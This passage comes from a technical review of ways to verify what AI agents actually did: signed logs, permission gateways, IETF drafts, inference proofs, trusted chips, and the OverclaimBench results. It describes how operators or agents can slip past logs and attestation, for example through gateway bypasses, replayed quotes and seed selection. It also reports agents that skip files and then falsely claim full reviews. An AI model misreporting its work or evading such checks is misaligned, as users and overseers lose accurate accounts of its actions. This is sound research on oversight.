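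The hardware samples help show that the work took place, because a claim of long training would be suspicious if the graphics card had been idle. They are less useful for short runs. Another record covers an evaluation that lasted 1.8 seconds and produced eight samples, and K-Veritas reports that this is too little to judge. The signature still ties the numbers to the code that printed them.

### Adding permission to the record

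*Proof of Execution* combines the log with a check of whether the agent was allowed to act. The agent proposes an action, a gateway allows or refuses it, a separate "effector" carries it out, and a recorder seals each event. Before the run, a contract fixes what the agent may do. A validator then accepts the run only if all of these hold:

- A valid contract authorised the run from the start.
- The gateway allowed every action that had an effect, and the action stayed within its permission.
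- Nothing changed as a result of a refused action.
- The hashes and signatures are intact.
- The recorded inputs and settings match those saved for a replay.

In one example, an agent looks up a share price under a contract that allows it to fetch market prices. If the agent also tries to place an order, the gateway refuses, and the refusal goes into the log. If the log then shows a trade on that branch of the run, the validator rejects the run.

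The design's most practical idea is how it keeps the log complete. Only the effector has the credentials to make lasting changes, and it must get a sealed acknowledgement from the recorder before each one. As long as nobody else obtains such credentials and the recorder's key stays safe, no lasting change can happen without an earlier log entry. Completeness then depends on controlling passwords and keys, which companies already know how to do, though not perfectly.

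This guarantee covers only lasting changes, so it does not cover reading a file. For a review of 40 files, the same rule would have to apply to reading, so that only the gateway could open the files.

*Proof of Execution* also proves a limit on how often an attacker can get a false run accepted. Leaving aside a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, the limit is:

P(false run accepted) ≤ ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

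The three terms are the probabilities that an effect is missing from the log, that the run used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock ran out of order. The proof also assumes that the gateway's and the recorder's keys are uncompromised. The three terms have no stated values and depend on how well a company runs its systems, so the theorem identifies possible failures but doesn't show that they're unlikely.

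### Draft standards for agents

The IETF standard for receipts was written for software supply chains, where a statement might list the components of a program. It is expected to work elsewhere, and several drafts apply it to agents. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the operator signs a statement about each important action, and an independent custodian runs the transparency service.

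In Kühlewind and Birkholz's broader draft, the user's software, the agent and each outside service keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents was at fault. The records cover conversations, actions, handovers of authority and changes in permission, so that an auditor can follow the request from one company to the next.

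These proposals are at an early stage. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone replaces it. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session to form a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz posted a new version of their architecture in September, and even the field names in its example records are placeholders.

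A common format also won't help much unless different programs reach the same verdict on the same records. Mih (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, describes a trial in which two independently written programs agreed on only a minority of shared test cases. The remaining disagreement came from a condition that neither side had stated. Mih therefore wants all the rules for combining records written down, with test cases, so that a third party with no stake in a dispute can apply them and get the same answer as anyone else. The check itself would not use AI models.

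### True to the log or true to the event

Supporters of signed logs sometimes claim too much for them. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a signed format for an agent's messages and tool calls. The slides that introduced it at the IETF contain a promise of "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". Birkholz and colleagues are more careful in the standard for receipts, where they warn that the signer of a statement can make false statements, deliberately or by mistake, and that registering a statement proves only who produced it.

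Keita and Homan's formal definition has the same limit. Let R be the observer's record of the run, and let R* be a record that someone presents later with a signature σ*. They require that:

Pr[Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

The terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two inputs with the same hash, and both are practically zero. Keita and Homan conclude that a false record can pass only if someone breaks the signature scheme or the hash function. But they use "false" to mean "different from what the observer recorded". If the observer recorded something untrue, R is untrue and still passes every time.

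### Actions outside the gateway

An entry for file 12 is good evidence that the agent opened it, even if the log is missing other things. The lack of an entry shows that the agent didn't open the file only if the log is complete. Suppose an agent opens 95% of its files and the gateway fails to record 1% of those openings. When a file has no entry, the chance that the agent opened it anyway is:

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 0.16

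About one accusation in six would then be wrong. If the gateway missed only one opening in 10,000, that would fall to about one in 500. A log used to detect skipped work therefore has to be far more complete than one used to confirm completed work.

The agent may have another route to the files, such as a copy in a shared folder or a password in an old configuration file. The gateway may also record too little detail. If the agent runs a script that opens all 40 files, a log of tool calls has only one entry, for the script. The verifier would have to trust the script or record which files it opened, as K-Veritas does when it counts the files a run reads.

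AlphaBitCore tested its validator by altering logs and by making changes that skipped the gateway, with 10,000 trials of each kind of attack. The validator rejected every attack and accepted all the unaltered logs. But in the tests that skipped the gateway, the forbidden change still appeared in the log, without the required approval. The validator could not reject a change that never reached the log. *Proof of Execution* counts such a change as a failure of completeness, and says that the tests confirm the mechanism rather than the security of the system.

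### Runs that nobody sees

A perfect log of one run doesn't show how many other runs there were, so a company can still publish only its best run. Under the standard for receipts, readers should reject statements without a receipt from a service they trust. This stops a company from using an unregistered log, but the company can still hide the log of a bad run.

Keita and Homan's K-Veritas service registers every run when it ends, even if the run failed or someone interrupted it. The final record shows how many runs there were and how many the author kept, so an author who tried 20 times would have to publish a record showing 20 runs. The record for the small language model lists one run, which the author kept, and no failed or interrupted runs.

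Anchoring can't reveal runs that took place without K-Veritas, as Keita and Homan acknowledge. For ordinary experiments this leaves an easy way to cheat. Many programs start from a random seed, a number that fixes their later random choices. An author can try 20 seeds on another computer, choose the best, and run that one under K-Veritas. The record will show one run and no failures. If the results vary only by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 tries lands in the top 5% is:

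1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Agents are harder to rehearse in this way because their output often varies even when the settings stay the same. For experiments, Keita and Homan recommend that authors register their plans in advance, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A conference could also issue the seed after the author has registered the code, so that the author couldn't choose it. The author could still test many versions of the code beforehand, but a version that did well only because of a lucky seed would probably do worse with another.

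### When the operator is dishonest

A log that the agent can't reach can still be within reach of the company that runs the agent, which usually controls the gateway, the computer the gateway runs on and the tools behind it. The company could replace a tool with one that returns invented results, and the gateway would record them accurately.

K-Veritas is exposed to this problem because it runs on the author's own computer. Its signing service is data-blind, so it receives only a hash and can't check whether the hash came from a genuine run. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a modified operating system can feed K-Veritas false measurements. They reply that the tool still makes fraud harder. An author who could once invent results with a text editor now has to run a real computation or tamper with the operating system.

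They also say that someone who writes a demanding script to produce chosen numbers does most of the work of real research, which seems too optimistic. The script could train any model, ignore the outcome and print the desired result, which takes electricity but very little thought. Someone who read the published source code might notice this, but authors can withhold files and publish only their hashes. One record in the registry withholds four source files.

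Logs kept by independent systems, such as the server that holds the files, are a better defence. Under Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, an outside service records each request as it arrives instead of relying on the agent's report. If the server belongs to the user, the operator can't edit the server's log but might accuse the user of editing it. Both sides would therefore benefit from sending hashes of their logs to a transparency service the same day.

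Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators in every role who conspire. A specialised chip that signs a statement of which software is running could show that nobody had altered the gateway, but not that the tools behind it returned true results. Anyone who steals the signing service's key can also sign any log. Keita and Homan suggest changing the key regularly, having outside audits and using several independent services.

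### Privacy and the right to erase

A full log of an agent's work may contain the user's messages, medical details or business secrets. Most of these designs therefore publish or submit only hashes and keep the contents elsewhere. This protects the contents, as long as nobody can guess them. If an entry contains only a phone number, someone can hash every possible number until one matches, unless the gateway added a secret random value to the entry before hashing it.

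Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registering even a well-protected hash reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. The identifiers that link records across companies can also reveal who took part and roughly how large the job was. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them. Both measures make it harder for anyone else to connect the records and work out everything that happened.

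Separate storage also lets the operator get rid of evidence. If the log's public part is a hash and the operator deletes the contents, the hash proves that an entry existed but not what was in it. Some deletions are legitimate, since European law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data. One IETF draft for agent audit trails uses "tombstones", markers that replace deleted content while the chain stays valid. A verifier can then see that someone removed an entry's contents, but has to decide whether privacy was the real reason. Giving an encrypted copy to an independent party would make it harder for the operator to destroy evidence, but one more organisation would have to honour erasure requests.

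### Cost and use so far

K-Veritas had 43 records in fields from robotics to databases in its public registry in October 2026. Keita and Homan describe only records of experiments, not of agent sessions. They compare the extra work to adding a logging library but give no measurements.

AlphaBitCore measured its own prototype on one computer, with 1,000 trials of each task:

| Task | Direct calls | With *Proof of Execution* | Increase |
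|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five steps in sequence | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| 50 actions in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The delay was 2.5 to 2.7 milliseconds in each case, which few users would notice. A typical log of eight events took about 1.1 kilobytes after compression, so 10,000 runs a day for 30 days would need about 330 megabytes. Saving everything the agent read, which a replay requires, could multiply that by 10 to 100.

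These figures come from the company that designed the system, and they leave out the effects of running the recorder independently. The gateway and the recorder shared a computer, so no message had to cross a network. If another organisation ran the recorder, the effector would have to wait for a reply over the network before every lasting change. If the recorder went offline, the agent would have to stop making changes until the recorder came back.

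## The view that the computation itself should be proved or repeated

Even a signed, hash-chained log is only as reliable as whatever made the entries. Suppose a server's log records which model answered each request by copying the name from a settings file. If someone loads cheaper weights without changing the file, the log will be complete and correctly signed but will name the wrong model. The customer is unlikely to notice. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a customer of a hosted model receives only text, and so can't tell which model wrote it, whether the provider compressed the weights to save money, or whether it cut the answer short.

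Supporters of this view would check the calculation instead. A language model produces its output by doing arithmetic on its weights and its input. Let W be the weights, x the input text, r the random values that decide between possible next tokens, and F the program that runs the model. The claim that the model gives the reply y is then:

y = F(W, x, r)

The provider publishes a commitment to the weights W in advance, so it can't switch them later. Anyone who can confirm the equation doesn't have to trust the provider's staff, log or server security. A verifier can confirm it by running the model again, checking a mathematical proof, or relying on a chip that signs a statement of what it ran.

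### From an equation to an event

If the equation linking a model's input to its output is true, it would be true even if nobody had ever run the model on that input. A valid proof also shows that someone did the calculation, but that could have been anyone with the weights, at any time. Showing that a provider ran the model for a particular user on Tuesday requires further evidence.

The user can set the earliest time the computation could have run by putting a fresh random value, called a nonce, into the request. In Solberg's design, the seed for r depends on the user's nonce. This also stops the provider from trying many seeds and sending the reply it prefers.

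A reply can show the latest time at which the computation could have happened. Suppose the user received a long reply on Tuesday, and a proof made on Friday shows that the committed model gives exactly that text for that input and seed. Someone must then have had the model's output by Tuesday. An insurer would also need evidence that the user hasn't backdated the reply, such as a receipt for its hash from a transparency service.

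Short replies are weaker evidence of which model was used. If the reply is "Yes", a cheaper model could have written it on Tuesday, and the provider could run the expensive model only on Friday, to make the proof. The proof would be valid even though the claim that the expensive model wrote Tuesday's reply was false. The proof also doesn't show who gave the reply, so the provider has to sign the request and the reply together before anyone can hold the provider accountable for them.

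### Running the model again

Anyone who has the weights can run the model on the same input and compare the results. This suits open models, and closed models when the company gives auditors access.

Running a model twice on the same input often gives different outputs, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the rounded total can depend on the order of addition. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, since each 0.4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. A graphics processor adds up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. The differences are tiny, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen-3-235B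 produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input, even though it always picked its highest-scoring token.

Special software can remove these differences if the model, the program and the chip all stay the same, and a verifier can then demand an exact match. Many providers use several kinds of chip and program, so Karvonen and colleagues developed a statistical test, Token-DiFR, that tolerates small mismatches:

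1. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed.
2. The verifier feeds the input and the provider's whole reply through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. This often processes text three to five times as fast as generating it.
3. At each position, the verifier gives every possible token i a score zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. Here ℓᵢ is the model's own score, T is the temperature (a setting for how random the choice is), and gᵢ is random noise computed from the seed. The verifier would have picked the token with the highest score.
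4. The verifier subtracts the score of the provider's token from the highest score. If they picked the same token, the difference is zero.
5. The verifier caps very large differences, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

If the verifier's token scores 12.31 and the provider's scores 12.29, rounding could explain the gap. If the provider's token scores only 8, something else probably differed.

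More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. When a provider stored the weights in 4 bits to save memory, the test distinguished its output from honest output with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the test also detected a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 within a few thousand tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the temperature change was harder to detect when honest providers used two kinds of chip, because their results varied more.

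The verifier chooses the rate of false alarms. A threshold that flags 1% of honest batches would flag an honest provider about 100 times in 10,000 batches, so a single flag is a reason to test more, not proof of cheating. A small change can also go unnoticed in the average. If an operator changes "15 files" to "40 files" in a batch of 3,000 tokens, one altered token adds at most 1/3,000 of the cap to the average. The test is therefore good evidence about how a provider generally runs its model, but weaker evidence about any one sentence.

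*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method in which the provider also saves a fingerprint of the model's internal activations, using 258 bytes per 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes the activations and checks them against the fingerprint. In the paper's own tests, the method detected every unauthorised change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method's single threshold fails on minor changes such as compressed weights, so the perfect score may depend on which changes the tests included.

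Karvonen and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. A provider could write any text, such as "I read all 40 files", run the model over it afterwards, and submit perfect fingerprints. The fingerprints show that the model can process the text, which they call "reconstructability", but not that the model wrote it. Token-DiFR makes this much harder to fake, because nearly every token must be the one the shared seed selects.

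These checks take little enough computation to be practical for work done on strangers' computers. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a reasoning model on machines around the world, validators could use TOPLOC to audit text up to 100 times as fast as the machines generated it. They could reduce the work further by checking only random batches. The machines' owners didn't know which batches would be checked, and they lost money for invalid work.

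Repeating a whole agent run is harder than repeating one reply. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared repeated runs on invented financial tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled data errors, it recorded the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative price, but only the first called the tool that refers a case to a person. Someone who reran the agent and got the same decision still wouldn't know whether the original run had called that tool.

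A verifier can avoid this problem by keeping the original trace and checking each of the model's steps against the text before it, including the recorded tool results. This check works only if those results are genuine.

### Proving the calculation

Rerunning a model takes its weights, which many companies keep secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can show that the equation holds without revealing them. In outline, the method works like this:

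1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It replaces the model's rounded arithmetic with an exact version in whole numbers, so that each input and seed have only one correct output.
3. It writes the calculation as a circuit, a very long list of equations that link the weights, the input, every intermediate value and the output. One equation might be c = a × b. For more complicated functions, the values have to appear together in a fixed table.
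4. It runs the model and commits to all the intermediate values.
5. Random challenges combine the equations into a few checks, which almost certainly fail if any equation is false.

The last step works because two different one-variable polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. The prover encodes its values as polynomials. If one value is wrong, a check at a point chosen at random from N candidates misses the error with probability at most d/N. Solberg's system draws these points from a set of about 2¹²⁴, and Solberg puts the chance of error in each round of the proof at 2⁻¹⁰³.

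Solberg also had to close a loophole in the arithmetic. To save time, the system does arithmetic modulo a prime p of about 2.13 billion, so it treats 5 and p + 5 as the same number. A dishonest prover could use this to satisfy an equation with the wrong values. Every equation therefore has limits that keep both sides below p.

Proofs for large models became much faster in 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a research prototype. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

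| System | Model | Parameters | Tokens | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 1,000 | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 1,024 | about 9 seconds each, in batches |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 16,384 | 398 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 | 121.8 seconds |

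Maverick takes less computation to run than its size suggests, because it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Even so, FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally. A proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can check it in about 20 seconds. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same text with its whole-number version of the model, and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That would be a lot of time and money to spend on every chatbot message, but little to spend on a disputed trade or a safety test.

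By default, FlashProve checks only the token that the model would choose next after a given text. Users can also check every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and Solberg notes that a truncated reply would pass as a complete one. Sable's proof covers every token, the random choices and where the model stopped. But it is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so for now it suits open models.

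Both systems prove the whole-number version of the model, which is not quite the model that people normally use. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched FlashProve's version at every token. This is unsurprising. Solberg cites rates at which the two versions choose different tokens, the lower of which is 6.8%. If the differences were independent, the chance that a reply of 100 tokens matched throughout would be:

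0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

An honest provider would therefore fail the strict check almost every time unless it served the whole-number version, which may be less accurate. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The Qwen3 versions score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests, so the loss may be acceptable for many uses.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to remove this obstacle with proofs for ordinary serving, including random sampling. The claim needs independent confirmation. Song's main result took 450 seconds of processor time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the formal argument that this version hides everything it should is unfinished.

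*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method that gives less certainty. The provider commits to every intermediate value, then reveals only those along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, an older system that proves the whole calculation, took 388 seconds. A provider that altered only a small part of the work might escape detection, as with random checks on the 40 files, so the method suits repeated audits better than a single disputed run.

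### Trusting a chip

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that keeps a program and its data out of reach of the computer's owner. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a model there takes at most about 30% longer than usual. Producing a mathematical proof of the computation takes far longer.

The chip hashes each piece of software as it loads, and each hash is called a measurement. A special register chains the measurements, like entries in a hash-chained log, so its final value depends on everything that loaded and in what order. Software can add to this register but can't set it to a chosen value. When a verifier sends a nonce, the chip signs the register's value and the nonce together with a key that never leaves the chip. This signed statement is called a quote. The verifier checks that the key belongs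 to a genuine chip, that the register has the value expected for the approved software, and that the nonce is the one it just sent.

*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) extends the method to an agent's actions by adding a hash of the recorded outcome to the register. In tests with a simulated chip, the verifier rejected the quote after Sokolov replaced the outcome. The quote therefore ties the recorded outcome to the software but doesn't show that the outcome is true.

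All this depends on the chip keeping its key secret. Grigor and colleagues warn that trusted hardware remains vulnerable to key extraction. Since 2025, researchers have published attacks in which someone with physical access to a server taps the connection between its processor and its memory to recover protected keys. Someone with a stolen key can sign a quote for software that never ran. The chip is supposed to keep the operator honest, but the operator often has the easiest access to the machine. The risk is lower when an independent data centre houses the machine.

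The software that checks quotes can also fail. Sokolov found that part of Project Veraison, an open-source reference program for checking them, never compared the nonce in the quote with the one it had sent. Someone who had recorded one good quote could present it again after changing the software it described, and still pass. The program's report repeated the current nonce, which made it look as if the comparison had been made.

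The flaw affected both of Veraison's schemes for TPMs, a common type of security chip. Sokolov demonstrated it in one and found it in the source code of the other. Three schemes for other hardware made the comparison. With one extra line of code and a rule that rejects a mismatch, the verifier rejected the replayed quote. Sokolov reported the flaw in June 2026. A maintainer has since approved a change that makes the quote's nonce available for comparison, but the change doesn't include the rule. Veraison's code is a reference for others to build on, so the flaw doesn't show that any particular company accepted old quotes.

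### From one calculation to a whole agent

An agent's run contains many model and tool calls, often on computers owned by different companies. Grigor and colleagues propose VET, a framework that combines separate evidence for each call. It is meant to let a verifier check an agent's output without trusting the host, the party that runs the agent's software.

Each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools, and the method for verifying each one. A hash of the document serves as the agent's identifier, so an agent with another model or tool has a different identity. A trace is valid if every step fits the document. Grigor and colleagues then define when a message m is authentic:

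m is authentic ⇔ there is a valid trace τ in which m is an output or a tool request

The scheme must be complete, meaning that the verifier always accepts a genuine output with its proof. It must also be sound, meaning that a dishonest host has only a negligible chance of getting an inauthentic output accepted. The whole scheme provably has both properties if the evidence for each component does, but only against attackers that every component can withstand. If the evidence for the model depends on a notary and the evidence for the price data depends on a chip, someone who compromises either one can forge part of the trace.

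The definition of authenticity has the same form as the existential definition of capability, because it requires only that a valid trace exists. Grigor and colleagues add in a footnote that the message must come from an actual run. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so the evidence for each step must guarantee it.

For models behind a web service, that evidence is an authenticated web session. In an ordinary secure connection, the host holds the same session keys as the server and could write a false transcript, so the transcript wouldn't convince anyone else. VET therefore adds a notary that holds part of the connection's secret. Neither the host nor the notary can complete the session alone, and the notary never sees the text. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, and the host can reveal selected parts while hiding passwords or private prompts.

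Grigor and colleagues measured the delay with short messages. They also tested a proxy, in which a trusted chip forwards the messages and vouches for them:

| Model | Direct | Proxy | Notary, first message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
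| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

They describe the overhead as typically below three times the direct call. That is true of the first message, but by the 32nd, four of the five models exceed it. The host sends the whole conversation again with each request, so the notary has more and more to process. Their notaries also accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per session. Forty files of 10 kilobytes each would be more than six times that limit.

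The method works well for occasional, valuable decisions. In a trial with a trading agent, Grigor and colleagues used a proxy for public market data and a notary for the model, and each decision took 5.8 seconds.

A notarised session shows what the model company's server sent, but the verifier still has to trust that company about which model ran. VET also doesn't prevent a host from showing only the outputs it likes, delaying outputs, or presenting an old proof as new. Grigor and colleagues say VET doesn't yet achieve their stronger goal of "host-independent autonomy", under which a verifier could authenticate every visible output and the host couldn't covertly influence the agent's decisions. The framework also assumes one model that calls tools in sequence, so it doesn't cover an agent that divides the 40 files among subagents working in parallel.

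### A perfect proof about the 40 files

Suppose an operator presents a valid proof that the committed model ended Tuesday's run with the words "I read every file". The proof shows that the model wrote those words, but not that they are true. It would be just as valid if the agent had opened only 15 files, or if the input had told the model to write that sentence.

The input x is more informative. If the operator proves every model call in the run and the user has a copy of the files, the verifier can look for each file's contents in the inputs. By the lenient standard of Smyth and colleagues, this settles which files the agent read. It can also show that the agent skipped a file, which a log can do only if it is complete. The model gets text only from its inputs during a run, so if nothing from file 12 appears in any of them, the model didn't receive file 12. The operator has to include the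 calls made by subagents, because the main agent might receive only a summary of what they read.

Current systems can't prove such a run. If each file has 500 lines and each line takes ten tokens, the project contains 200,000 tokens. That is about 12 times the longest text in Solberg's tests and almost 200 times FlashProve's limit. The operator could split the review into smaller calls, but FlashProve would need roughly 200 calls for the files alone, and the agent might miss a fault that involves two distant files.

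A critic may object that the operator could have invented the tool results in the input. Supporters reply that a notary can attest to what a web service returned, and a chip can attest to a program that reads files. The user needs neither for the 40 files, because anyone with the original hashes can check that the contents are genuine.

The reply is weaker when the information comes from the outside world. Grigor and colleagues assume that every outside service in an agent's identity document behaves as specified. If an agent looks up a share price, a notarised session proves that the website sent that price, but the price may be wrong. How much this matters depends on the service. An airline's database largely determines whether a passenger has a booking, so an authentic copy of the entry nearly settles the question. But if an agent reports that a crew has repaired a pump, it can authenticate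 at most a message from the crew's computer. To find out whether the pump works, the verifier needs evidence from another source, such as a flow meter or a person who inspects the pump.

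## How often agents' reports depart from what they did

Users would rarely need signed logs, notaries and proofs, which all cost money and slow agents down, if they could rely on the agent's closing message. In 2026, several groups measured how reliable these messages are. Their figures for misleading or false reports range from about 20% to 80%, largely because they counted different things.

### File reviews with a known answer

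The most detailed figures come from OverclaimBench, a benchmark by Smyth and colleagues that consists of five jobs: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files), a release check on a payments service (221 files), a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan drawn from 519 documents in a software team's backlog. Each of twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts did not pressure the agents to lie, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

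A program searched the agents' tool output to find which files had reached the model. As before, a file counted if the output contained at least one line that occurs in no other file. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each agent's final message and any saved report, and sorted the incomplete runs by what the agent had told the user.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. The agent claimed a full review in 409 of these runs, didn't mention the omission in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Those two groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

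| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
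| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. A report can also be literally true but omit something important. After a release check, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Grok-4.6 seldom made an outright false claim, but in more than half of its runs it did not mention that its review was incomplete. This has much the same effect on a user who assumes the review was complete unless told otherwise.

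The judge could have misclassified some reports. Smyth and colleagues had it judge every incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap, so the 80.4% figure is more reliable than the split between those two groups. This agreement shows that the judge is consistent, but a person might still classify some reports differently.

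OpenAI has reported that an earlier model, o3, made fewer false claims after being trained on impossible tasks and rewarded for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work and still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This is discouraging for the view that training can make reports honest, but doesn't refute it. Nobody gave o3 the same five jobs, so the rate might have been even higher without such training.

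### What the false claims concealed

The five jobs contained 15 planted defects, such as a disabled fraud alarm. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file.

Skipped reading explains much of this. The agent reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to recognise it had reached the model, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The mix of jobs also differed between the groups, so the ratio of 1.8 doesn't isolate the effect of a false claim. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more of the defects (76.8%), partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But those agents had warned the user that the review was incomplete.

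The 32.4% matters too. An agent can truthfully report that it touched every file and still miss nearly a third of what is wrong.

### What a claim of completeness is worth

Suppose a user receives a report from one of these runs, picked at random, and it claims that the agent read every file. The agents made 409 such claims falsely. The judge didn't record how many of the 366 complete runs made the claim, but it can't be more than 366. The share of true claims is therefore at most:

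366 / (366 + 409) ≈ 0.47

Agents completed the review in 32% of runs, so a user who hadn't yet read the report could have put the chance of a complete review at 32%. If the report claims that the agent read everything, that chance rises to 47% at most. The true figure is probably lower, because some agents completed the review without claiming to have read everything. In one security audit, for example, GPT-5.6-luna read every line of all 100 files but only listed the areas it had covered.

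The ceiling also depends on what the user means by "read". In about 220 runs, only 19.3% of the total, the agent took in every line by which the program could identify a file. If "read" means every line, the share of true claims is at most 220 / (220 + 409), or about 35%. The lenient ceiling varies by model, from 69% for Grok-4.6, which rarely claimed full coverage falsely, to 33% for GPT-5.6-luna and zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro, since none of Gemini's reviews was complete.

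None of these percentages carries over to other work. Let c be the share of jobs that an agent completes, t the probability that it claims completeness after a complete job, and f the probability that it does so after an incomplete one. Then:

P(complete | claimed) = ct / (ct + (1 − c)f)

In this test, c was 0.321 and f was 0.528, and setting t to 1 gives the 47%. If an agent completed 90% of easier jobs, and t and f stayed the same, about 94% of its claims would be true, although the agent would be no more honest. If confession training or some other method cut f to 5% on these same difficult jobs, about 90% of the claims would be true.

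Smyth and colleagues chose jobs on which c would be low. They used large projects with evidence spread over many files, partly because simpler projects didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general. A user who wants to know how reliable an agent's claim is has to estimate c and f for the jobs they actually give agents.

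### Reviews with subagents

Some agents chose to delegate part of the reading to subagents. To measure the effect, Smyth and colleagues ran the five jobs another 1,200 times with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
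| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |

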